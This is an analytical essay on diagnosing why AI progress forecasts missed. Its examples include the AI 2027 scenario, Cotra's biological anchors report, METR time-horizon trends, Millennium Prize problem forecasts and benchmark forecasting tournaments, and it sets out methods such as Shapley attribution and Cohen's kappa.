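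The faster trend began around the time of a change in method. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, in September 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem step by step before answering. A forecaster in 2023 couldn't have seen the change in the data, so their error comes from an unforeseen change of method. By late 2025 the new rate was visible, so a forecaster who still used the old one was making a growth error.

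People can also overreact to a new method. Epoch AI's analyst, who expected more than 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, says he gave too much weight to o3's jump from 2% to about 25% and relied too much on the benchmark's difficulty levels. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so he thought 75% was a reasonable forecast if models could solve most of the graduate ones. But models failed some of the supposedly easier problems and guessed the answers to some harder ones using informal arguments. This error about the shape of the curve made his forecast too fast.

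### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it with a pace multiplier, which is the actual speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation around October, about six months after publication, so the multiplier for valuation was about a third.

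OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points by mid-2025, but it rose 2.5, about a fifth as much. For METR's 80% time horizon, the multiplier is 1.04 against the path that the forecasting model implied, but 0.66 against the path in the published graph, which contained an error. Whether this forecast was right therefore depends on which path is treated as the forecast.

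One shortfall came from the baseline. The scenario estimated how much AI speeds up AI research, and AI Futures Project now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high. At the time, METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The project's estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so comparing the two shows almost no progress over a year in which the project thinks there was a good deal.

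Lifland and Kokotajlo's headline figure of about 65% depends on how they combined the predictions.

| Method of combining | Result in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Average or median of the categories | 58% to 66% |
| Mean of all the individual predictions | 75% |
| Median of all the individual predictions | 84% |

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight would have to average about 53% to give a mean of 75%. Grouping predictions by category keeps computing power from dominating the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer this method because they are most uncertain about what a given amount of computing power can achieve, and predictions about capabilities test that directly. Their reason is sensible, but the choice of method changes the result by about as much as five months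 of new data did. In July 2026 they raised their estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the multiplier to move the scenario's later dates. In *AI 2027*, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence runs through 2027, starting 21 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025 and ending 33 months after it. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With a multiplier of 0.75, it would end in late 2028. They also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which pushed their February estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

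Dividing by the multiplier treats the whole error as a growth error, but a fixed delay would fit the two gradings almost as well. At the end of 2025, nine months after publication, progress had run at 65% of the predicted pace, which put it about three months behind the scenario. By July 2026, after 15 months at 75%, it was a little under four months behind. If both gradings measured the same things, progress between them ran at about 90% of the predicted pace, though they may not have, and the July figure is preliminary. The distinction matters because a scenario that started too far ahead can be corrected by moving its dates back a few months, while the correction for one that grows too fast increases each year.

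A multiplier below 1 also doesn't mean the authors' median forecasts were equally far off. Todd notes that the scenario described the path they thought most likely, and that this came earlier than their median. If there is a long tail of slower possibilities, the most likely date for an event can be years before the date by which it has an even chance of happening.

### The biological anchors report

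Some forecasts come from a model with several inputs, and a scorer can check those inputs long before the predicted date. The best-known example is Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which asked when AI would cause a change as big as the Industrial Revolution. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, and how much would be needed to train a neural network that does as much. She averaged several such estimates, including one based on all the computation done by animal brains during evolution.

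She then estimated how fast the computation available for training would grow, based on how much companies would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Together these give the growth in "effective compute". The resulting median date was in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checks these inputs against data from Epoch AI, using a report card that John Crox wrote in 2025. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but she didn't account for companies also training their models for longer. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%, meaning that efficiency tripled each year.

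Cotra had warned that her estimate of algorithmic progress was her weakest input, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months, or falling by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers had optimised directly for narrow tests like this one and couldn't do so for a system that nobody had built.

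So there were two errors in the same direction. On a log scale, her adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3 accounts for about 30% of the miss, and the gap between 1.7 and 3 accounts for the rest. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

A simplified version of the model shows how this affected the final date. It assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate from 2020 and has to increase a trillionfold. The growth rate in the first row is the starting value in Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's.

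| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Date of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra) | 2.5 times | 2050 |
| 1.7 times (the AlexNet study) | 3.2 times | 2044 |
| 2.2 times (the same adjustment, upwards) | 4.2 times | 2039 |
| 3 times (Epoch AI) | 5.8 times | 2036 |
| 3 times, with the other inputs also corrected | 10.7 times | 2032 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone moves the date by roughly 14 years, and correcting everything moves it by roughly 18. The retrospective gives 3.6 times a year as the growth Cotra and Davidson expected, which would change the first date to 2042. But it gives the same number for the actual growth in physical computation, so one of the two may be a mistake.

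Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model moved the forecast date from around 2040 to about 2030. The faster inputs alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, so less progress remained.

The "true" value of the input is also disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. The higher figures measure how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved capability level falls, including through improvements made after the main training run. Cotra's model uses the compute needed to reach a new level, which may fall more slowly. If the rate had been 16 times a year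 since 2020, the simplified model would put the arrival in 2028, or in 2027 with the other inputs also corrected.

Cotra's starting point may have been wrong too. She estimated that algorithms in 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 422* on Astral Codex Ten relays a reader's objection that these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. A tenfold error in the starting point would move the date by about two and a half years at the growth rate Davidson assumed, and by about one year at the actual rate.

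A commenter on Astral Codex Ten instead attributes the late date to social pressure, arguing that the conclusion was more or less settled in advance and that Cotra would have offset a higher algorithmic figure by adjusting something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replies that she had only one usable study, and that even rounding its figure up would have given a date much too late. The table only partly supports his reply, since rounding up would have removed 11 of the 14 years that the algorithmic error added. Nobody can test the commenter's claim directly, but several inputs erred in the same direction, which is what either social pressure or a shared blind spot would produce.

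The model's range of dates was also too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that the model treated inputs such as algorithmic efficiency as single values. Using a range of 1.3 to 3 for algorithmic progress would by itself have spread the arrival date over 14 years. Cotra's results gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts.

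The inputs can be scored now, but the final date can't be because the event hasn't happened. When Alexander calls the 2050s date about twenty years too late, he is comparing it with current forecasts, which could also be wrong.

### Whether the trend is exponential

All of these corrections assume that the scorer knows the trend. Two forecasters can agree on every past measurement and still disagree about the next two years, and the dispute over METR's time horizons shows why past data can't settle their disagreement.

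METR fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of leading systems since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to 15 of the same systems. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first and then flattens. The inflection point of their curve, where growth stops speeding up, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

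That comparison favours the sigmoid for two reasons unrelated to how well it predicts future progress. The sigmoid has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues also chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, a 20% error on a two-hour horizon adds 576 to the total squared error, while a twofold overestimate of a two-minute horizon adds only 4, so the score mostly reflects the last few systems. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say that data alone can't rule out either curve.

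A sigmoid with ceiling K, early growth rate r and an inflection point at date t₀ has the formula K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))). Well before t₀, it is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)).

| Time | Sigmoid as a share of the exponential |
|---|---|
| Three doublings before the inflection point | 89% |
| One doubling before | 67% |
| At the inflection point | 50% |
| One doubling after | 33% |
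| Three doublings after | 11% |

Until the inflection point, the curves differ by less than a factor of two, and the measurements are not much more precise than that. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises the implied growth from about 10 to about 17 times a year. METR (2026) warns that many people overstate the precision of its measurements.

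Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau. They treat an AI system's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and reasoning, each following its own S-shaped curve. In their fit, the basic model's inflection point came in November 2024 and reasoning's was due in June 2026. A series of such curves can look like one exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving, so the forecast depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Uncertainty about the shape of the curve is therefore the same as uncertainty about unforeseen changes of method.

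The next AI model to come out did not fit the simple sigmoid, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. One model can refute that particular curve but can't rule out a plateau, since anyone can refit a sigmoid with a later inflection point after each release. Ge and colleagues' model with two technologies made a forecast close to METR's until about July 2026, when the two diverged. METR's public chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian, so it can't show which forecast is more accurate after that split. They think it would be difficult to extend METR's method to tasks longer than those in the current set, which take people up to 30 hours.

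A commenter in the discussion titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that horizons may be growing faster than exponentially, in which case extrapolating the trend would give an infinite horizon on a finite date. The commenter also calls the trend quite noisy and says it became statistically significant across companies only when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Because the result depends on one system, it is weak support for the forecast.

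Alexander proposes that people who don't trust any model of what causes a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 he would expect about seven more years. The rule gives a 7/(7 + 2), or 78%, chance that the trend lasts at least two more years. He cites forecasters who kept predicting that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and United Nations forecasters who kept predicting that birth rates would stop falling. He chose these examples because they were mistakes, though, so they don't show how often predictions that a trend will end are right. He also mentions aircraft speed records, where growth did stop.

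The rule's prediction also depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. The faster growth in time horizons was only about two years old in mid-2026, so the rule gives it an even chance of ending within the next two years.

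## Assigning one miss to several causes

Most misses have more than one cause. The AI Digest's revenue miss was easy to split because the forecast was a starting value multiplied by a growth rate. Few forecasts are that simple, but a scorer can still estimate how much each cause contributed by correcting the forecaster's assumptions one at a time:

1. Write down the forecast, the outcome and the measure of the miss.
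2. List every cause that might have contributed, before estimating the size of any of them.
3. Replace one assumption with what turned out to be true, leave the rest alone, and work out what the forecaster would then have said.
4. Record how much of the miss disappears.
5. Repeat for the other causes, and record whatever is left as unexplained.

Epoch AI did part of this when it put the correct baseline into the revenue forecast and found that much of the miss remained. Step 3 required only a multiplication in that case, but it usually requires a guess about what someone would have thought, and the scorer should label it as a guess.

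### Forecasts about famous mathematics problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Six were still unsolved when AI researchers began forecasting when AI would solve one. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked researchers about "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem", according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. They put this 27 years away, later than any of the other 38 tasks in the survey and ten years later than wiring a new house.

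AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next round, from December 2024, which produced the 2054 median that Todd cites. The wording probably changed little, since AI Impacts describes its surveys as very similar.

| Forecast | Event | Answer | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | AI solves problems such as a Millennium Prize problem | Even chance by about 2050 | 10% |
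| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Much the same | Even chance by about 2054 | 7% |
| Median LEAP expert, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps to | 60% by 2040 | 13% |
| Todd | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by December 2027 | 7% |

The percentages in the last column, except Todd's, are calculated from the published answers by assuming the same chance of a solution every year. People who expected the chance to grow as AI improved would have given lower figures. If the chance is the same every year, the researchers' 2054 and Todd's 7% are about the same forecast, although 2054 looks much further off.

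A quarter of LEAP's experts gave a solution by 2040 a chance of 81% or more, and another quarter gave it 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. But if the chance is the same each year, even 81% by 2040 means only about 22% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who did expect a solution soon, and he said so in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy".

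### What AI has solved so far

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which contains a proof by an internal AI system that a smoothly moving fluid can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the Navier–Stokes equations break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a computer checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify.

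The proof covers a fluid pushed by an outside force. The Clay institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system settled the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Many mathematicians care more about a fluid with no outside force. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on that case, written with help from AI, but they had not released the numerical calculation it depends on, according to Faisal's *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026).

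The Clay Mathematics Institute has been cautious about calling the Navier-Stokes problem settled. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (September 2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 2026) still referred to "claims" about it and described the institute's process for awarding prizes as unhurried.

The Riemann hypothesis leaves less room for argument. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof produced with the company's AI, Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had checked the proof, and two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement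 "a moment of enormous historic significance" and expects understanding the proof to be arduous.

Only one of the three readings below has clearly come true.

| Reading | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI produces a computer-checked proof of a Millennium problem | Yes, in September for Navier–Stokes and in November for the Riemann hypothesis |
| AI settles Navier–Stokes with no outside force | Not yet confirmed |
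| An AI working independently solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Still pending |

The last reading comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), where 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. That forecast may still prove too late, but nobody can count it as a miss yet. Todd doesn't defend his own forecast with a narrow reading and calls it "woefully off". Wording also doesn't explain the 2054 date well. If the AI Impacts question formats differed here by as much as they did for machines that can do every task, the format that gives earlier dates would have given a date of about 2046.

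### Splitting the 7% forecast

Todd names two causes. He didn't expect scores on FrontierMath to approach their maximum so fast, which is a pace error. He also thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. This is a scope error, because he underrated what a high score implies.

The logarithmic score is a convenient measure of this miss, because it turns probabilities that multiply into parts that add. The event happened, so the score for a 7% forecast is −ln(0.07), or 2.66. Suppose Todd thought there was a 20% chance that benchmarks would saturate quickly and a 35% chance that AI's skill would carry over to new results, and that the event needed both. Multiplying these gives 7%. (The two numbers are invented. Todd published no such split.)

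| Assumption corrected | Forecast afterwards | Part of the miss removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | None |
| Benchmarks saturate quickly | 35% | 1.61, or 61% |
| Skill also carries over to new results | 100% | 1.05, or 39% |

The split between causes depends mostly on the 35% in the middle row, which we can partly check against Todd's other forecasts. His dates for FrontierMath were about three and a half to four years too late. If his view of famous problems depended only on progress on FrontierMath, his corrected forecast for the end of 2027 would be the one he would originally have given for the second half of 2031. At a constant yearly chance, starting from August 2025, that is about 17%, and saturation would explain only about a third of the miss. The 35% is right only if he expected the chance to rise steeply as AI improved, which is plausible, but nobody recorded whether he did.

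OpenAI's researchers provide some evidence about what people expected once they knew that AI had nearly mastered the benchmark. On 1 September they ran an unreleased model on all six remaining problems, and the researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer. They almost certainly knew how high FrontierMath scores had climbed, and they had a better model than the public did. If they still thought success unlikely, knowing about saturation wasn't enough to predict it, and a large share of the miss probably comes from misjudging the step from benchmark problems to new results. But Brown's remark is compatible with any probability below a half, so we can't get a number from it.

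The same episode suggests that Todd's list omits one cause, which is how much effort a company would put in. OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours and spent millions of dollars on computing. It began the attempt after rumours that someone had resolved two of the problems. A forecaster could have judged the models correctly without foreseeing any of this. I still expect effort to explain little of a miss on a forecast with a December 2027 deadline, because some company would probably have made a similar attempt by then.

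Another weakness of the table is that it raises the forecast to 100% once both assumptions are corrected, so the two causes account for the whole miss by construction. A forecaster who knew both facts might have said only 80%, since the remaining problems could have been beyond any model. The 7% forecast could then be split into 25% × 35% × 80%, again with invented numbers. Saturation would account for about 52% of the miss and carry-over for 39%, with 8% left unexplained.

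### Why the order of replacement matters

The share of a miss assigned to each cause can depend on the order in which the scorer corrects the causes. For the AI Digest's revenue miss, the order changes the shares if the miss is split in dollars, but not if it is split logarithmically. The table uses the published figures and assumes that respondents took the organisers' $4.7 billion as the value at the end of 2024.

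| | Baseline corrected first | Growth corrected first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's part of the miss | $5.8 billion | $8.1 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Growth's part of the miss | $8.6 billion | $6.3 billion | $7.5 billion |

Each cause gets a larger share of the miss when it is counted last, because a larger baseline and faster growth each add more dollars when the other is already included.

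Logarithms remove the problem only when the causes simply multiply. In the mathematics example, that requires the two beliefs to be independent. But a forecaster who saw AI master FrontierMath would probably become more confident that it could also find new results. Suppose Todd gave carry-over a 35% chance if benchmarks saturated quickly, but only a 10% chance overall. His forecast is still 20% × 35%, or 7%. If he had first learned that skill carries over, his forecast would have jumped to 70% (0.07 ÷ 0.10), because fast saturation accounts for 7 of the 10 percentage points he gave carry-over.

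| Corrected first | Forecast after one correction | Saturation's share | Carry-over's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 35% | 61% | 39% |
| Carry-over | 70% | 13% | 87% |
| Average of the two orders | | 37% | 63% |

The usual remedy is to calculate the split in every possible order and average the results. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. The parts add up to the whole miss, and a cause's share does not depend on its place in the order. The scorer needs one forecast for each combination of corrected assumptions, or eight for three causes and 32 for five. Each forecast is a guess about someone's beliefs, so it is better to stop at three or four causes.

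An average share can hide large differences between orders, so a scorer who reports that saturation explains 37% should add that its share was 13% in one order and 61% in the other. Splitting one cause into two can also change the shares of the rest, so scorers have good reason to settle the list of causes before calculating.

### What written reasons can show

The reasons a forecaster wrote down at the time are usually the best evidence of what they assumed, and they can reveal errors that the forecast alone would not explain. On the machine learning benchmark RE-Bench, some AI Digest respondents forecast scores above 1.82, which seems to be the highest possible score. After reading their reasons, Epoch AI's analyst suspects they never considered that there was a limit. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents' reasons showed that they had started from 55% instead of o3's 71.7%, probably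 because the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened.

However, few forecasters explain their forecasts, and explanations are often missing where a scorer most needs them. Several hundred people answered each of the AI Digest's benchmark questions, but only a few dozen gave reasons. People who forecast less than 0.9 on RE-Bench, well below the outcome of 1.13, explained very little, and some wrote things like "this was a naive guess". Those who gave reasons may have thought harder than the rest, so their reasons may not be typical.

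LEAP has far more material. Its organisers analysed 1.7 million words of its panelists' reasons, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. On the Millennium problem question, panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind. He had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. A different company published the Navier–Stokes proof 20 months after he spoke.

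Comparing the two groups suggests that trust in AI companies explains part of their disagreement, but people who already expected fast progress may have been more willing to quote the remark. The reasons people give may not be the ones that influenced them. Cotra first blamed her revenue miss on misreading the question, then realised that she would have given the same number anyway. Hinton has offered two different explanations for his radiology forecast.

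A forecast can be wrong even when the reasons for it are good. The AI Digest's respondents expected too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that its tasks suit reasoning models, that companies work hard to score well on it, and that scores rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the curve. Someone determined to find a mistake in these reasons could probably invent one, but Epoch AI's analyst thinks they were broadly right. The analyst finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped at 80.9% and allows that this may have been chance.

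Hindsight makes it easier to find causes for a miss. Todd named his two causes after AI had solved a famous problem. If the year had passed without a solution, he might have cited his doubt about the gap between known answers and new insights as the reason he was right. The doubt would have been equally reasonable when he forecast 7%. One safeguard is to examine accurate forecasts along with the misses. If a supposed cause appears just as often in both, it probably doesn't explain the misses.

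### Having several people classify the causes

At least two people with no stake in the result should assign the causes independently. Before they learn the outcome, they write down what the forecaster seems to have assumed. Once they know the outcome, they classify the miss as framing, scope, pace or unexplained. If they see several causes, they give each a share of the miss.

They should compare their answers before discussing them and publish how often they agreed. The raw percentage is flattering when one category is common. Suppose two people classify 40 misses and agree on 28, or 70%. If each of them labels 60% of the misses as pace, 20% as scope, 10% as framing and 10% as unexplained, they would agree on 42% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

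κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.70 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or 0.48, so the two people reached about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With so few misses, the result could easily have been 0.3 or 0.7. If they gave each cause a percentage share of the miss instead of choosing one label, the scorer should publish both sets of shares, because averaging 30% and 60% would suggest a precision that neither person's judgement supports.

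The raters need the "unexplained" category and permission to use it often. They should choose it when no written reason or recorded number supports any of the listed causes, or when a miss remains after they have corrected every assumption they can identify. Without it, they would have to assign misses that reflect bad luck or missing evidence to the other three categories, probably most often to pace, because almost any forecast that was too low looks like a failure to expect fast progress.

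Agreement doesn't show that the raters are right. Two people who follow the same AI news may favour the same explanation, and two language models trained on similar text are even more likely to. It helps to include someone who knows forecasting but not AI, and to give all the raters a few invented misses whose causes the scorer chose. If they can't identify those causes, their judgments about real misses deserve little weight.

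## Testing whether an error recurs and correcting for it

Knowing why one forecast missed helps improve the next one only if the same error recurs. An error recurs if it appears in separate forecasting rounds with the same kind and direction, and no single shared event explains it. Finding such an error requires at least two rounds in which similar people answered similar questions, and few series of AI forecasts come close to that.

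### Repeated forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a prediction platform. Between 60 and 70 people forecast what the best AI scores on four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each of the next four years. The results for the first deadline are below.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
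| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. On MATH, AI had almost reached the 52% that the forecasters expected for 2025. The misses may partly have been due to a framing error, because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, who published his own forecasts, thought the MMLU result would have had a 40% chance of falling inside his range without that limit, but that the MATH result would still have been far outside it. Steinhardt paid another group, Samotsvety, to forecast MATH for 2026 with no such limit, and the 2022 score was already at about their 75th percentile.

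The direction of the MATH error also depended on the release date of one model. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3%, came out on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low.

In the summer of 2022, Steinhardt and the Metaculus community made new forecasts for June 2023 on the same two benchmarks. Steinhardt's forecasts appear in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

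| Median forecast in July 2022 | MATH (outcome 69.6%) | MMLU (outcome 86.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 74% | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |

Hypermind's MATH forecasts improved from 38 points too low to 6, but its MMLU forecasts worsened from 10 points too low to 14. The MMLU miss was partly avoidable. Chinchilla, which held the record, was much weaker than Minerva on science subjects, and Steinhardt calculated that one model with the strengths of both would already score 74.2%. Four weeks before Hypermind closed the question, he said publicly that its forecast of 72.5% seemed too low.

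Steinhardt had noted that he had underestimated progress before and should perhaps adjust upwards. The outcomes landed at his 41st percentile on MATH and his 66th on MMLU, which is about as good a sign of calibration as two forecasts can give. *AI forecasting two years in* ranks Metaculus level with Steinhardt or slightly ahead of him, and Hypermind last. The MATH result again depended on a detail of the rules. The paper that set the record also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but it used training data that the question didn't allow. If that method had counted, the forecasts of 73% and 74% would have been too low.

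Metaculus has run two series of AI forecasting questions. In late 2019 and early 2020, some of its top forecasters and a number of AI safety experts answered questions on a separate part of the site. Of these, 34 have resolved, 23 of them yes/no questions and 11 about quantities. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no sign that these forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic about progress. Open Philanthropy commissioned the later series, a tournament with prize money. Forecasts on the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved showed no overall bias either.

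Forecasters' errors on the 69 questions differed by subject. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error. The errors on benchmarks and on the other subjects cancelled out, so a scorer who looked only at the total would have found nothing to correct.

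On questions about quantities, the average logarithmic score fell from 1.77 in the earlier series to 0.70 in the tournament (higher is better, and spreading the probability evenly scores 0). But the questions were different, and only 11 of the earlier ones were about quantities, far too few to check whether the benchmark error was already there. Prieto also doubts that some of the questions measured AI progress. The supercomputer rankings, for example, mostly reflect machines built for scientific simulations.

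LEAP's expert panel has underestimated benchmark progress in several rounds, including on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025. In spring 2026, the panel's median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours, but a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours implies that the record, which was 1.5 hours on 20 April, would double 1.2 times in a little over eight months, or once every seven months. METR's original trend had the same pace, but its estimates of the doubling time since 2024 were 109 and 89 days. At those rates, the 80% horizon would have reached between 7.6 and 11 hours by the end of the year. The median expert in April 2026 was apparently still expecting the older, slower trend, the mistake Todd says he had corrected in his own forecasts by the end of 2025.

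Nobody can score this forecast before 31 December. If METR publishes no higher figure by then, the official record will stay at 3.1 hours and the median will count as slightly too high. That error would reflect METR's publication schedule much more than AI capabilities.

### Dates for distant milestones

AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same questions in four surveys. The date by which they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people hardly moved for six years and then jumped.

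| Survey | Date for a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that the jump reflects an old habit of placing advanced AI 15 to 25 years in the future, rather than a real change of mind. People with that habit would predict a date about a year later each year. The researchers' predicted date instead became earlier, and only their 2023 forecast falls within the 15-to-25-year range.

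Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Dates already within ten years have less room to move, which may explain some of the difference.

The forecast date for AI solving famous mathematics problems became less accurate, moving from about 2050 in the 2023 survey to about 2054 in the next one. AI reached the milestone less than two years after the later survey.

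Levermore's scoring of the 2016 survey showed no constant bias either. Six milestones were reached well before their median dates and four were overdue, so shifting all the dates in the same direction would have improved the forecasts for one group and worsened them for the other.

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its panelists to forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. No one will know the outcome until 2040, but the change is useful for studying how people update their forecasts.

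### Bold yearly predictions

The State of AI Report is weaker evidence, because its authors choose and grade their own predictions and attach no probabilities to them. They have made about ten predictions a year since 2018. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses (State of AI Report, 2026).

| Year of prediction | Graded | Hits | Partial hits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
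| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Yearly differences this large would occur more than half the time even if the forecaster's hit rate stayed at 48%, so last year's two hits are weak evidence of a decline.

The report attributes most of its misses to timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That happened, but only by 2022. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which also happened later than expected. Both predictions were too early, whereas most benchmark forecasts were too late. But these events depended on governments and investors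 and were deliberately chosen to be unlikely, so a correction based on them shouldn't carry over to benchmarks.

### The errors side by side

The table lists the errors found in each round. "Gap" means nobody has published a test for the error, so it may be there.

| Round | Framing | Scope | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus series, 2019–20 | Gap | Gap | No clear direction |
| Metaculus tournament, scored June 2023 | Gap | Possible, since some questions had little to do with AI progress | Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on computing power and papers |
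| Hypermind, for June 2022 | Limit on the width of ranges | Gap | Too slow on three benchmarks of four |
| Hypermind, for June 2023 | Gap | Gap | Slightly too slow on MATH, much too slow on MMLU |
| 2022 tournament on threats to humanity | Gap | Possible on the Olympiad | Too slow on all four AI questions |
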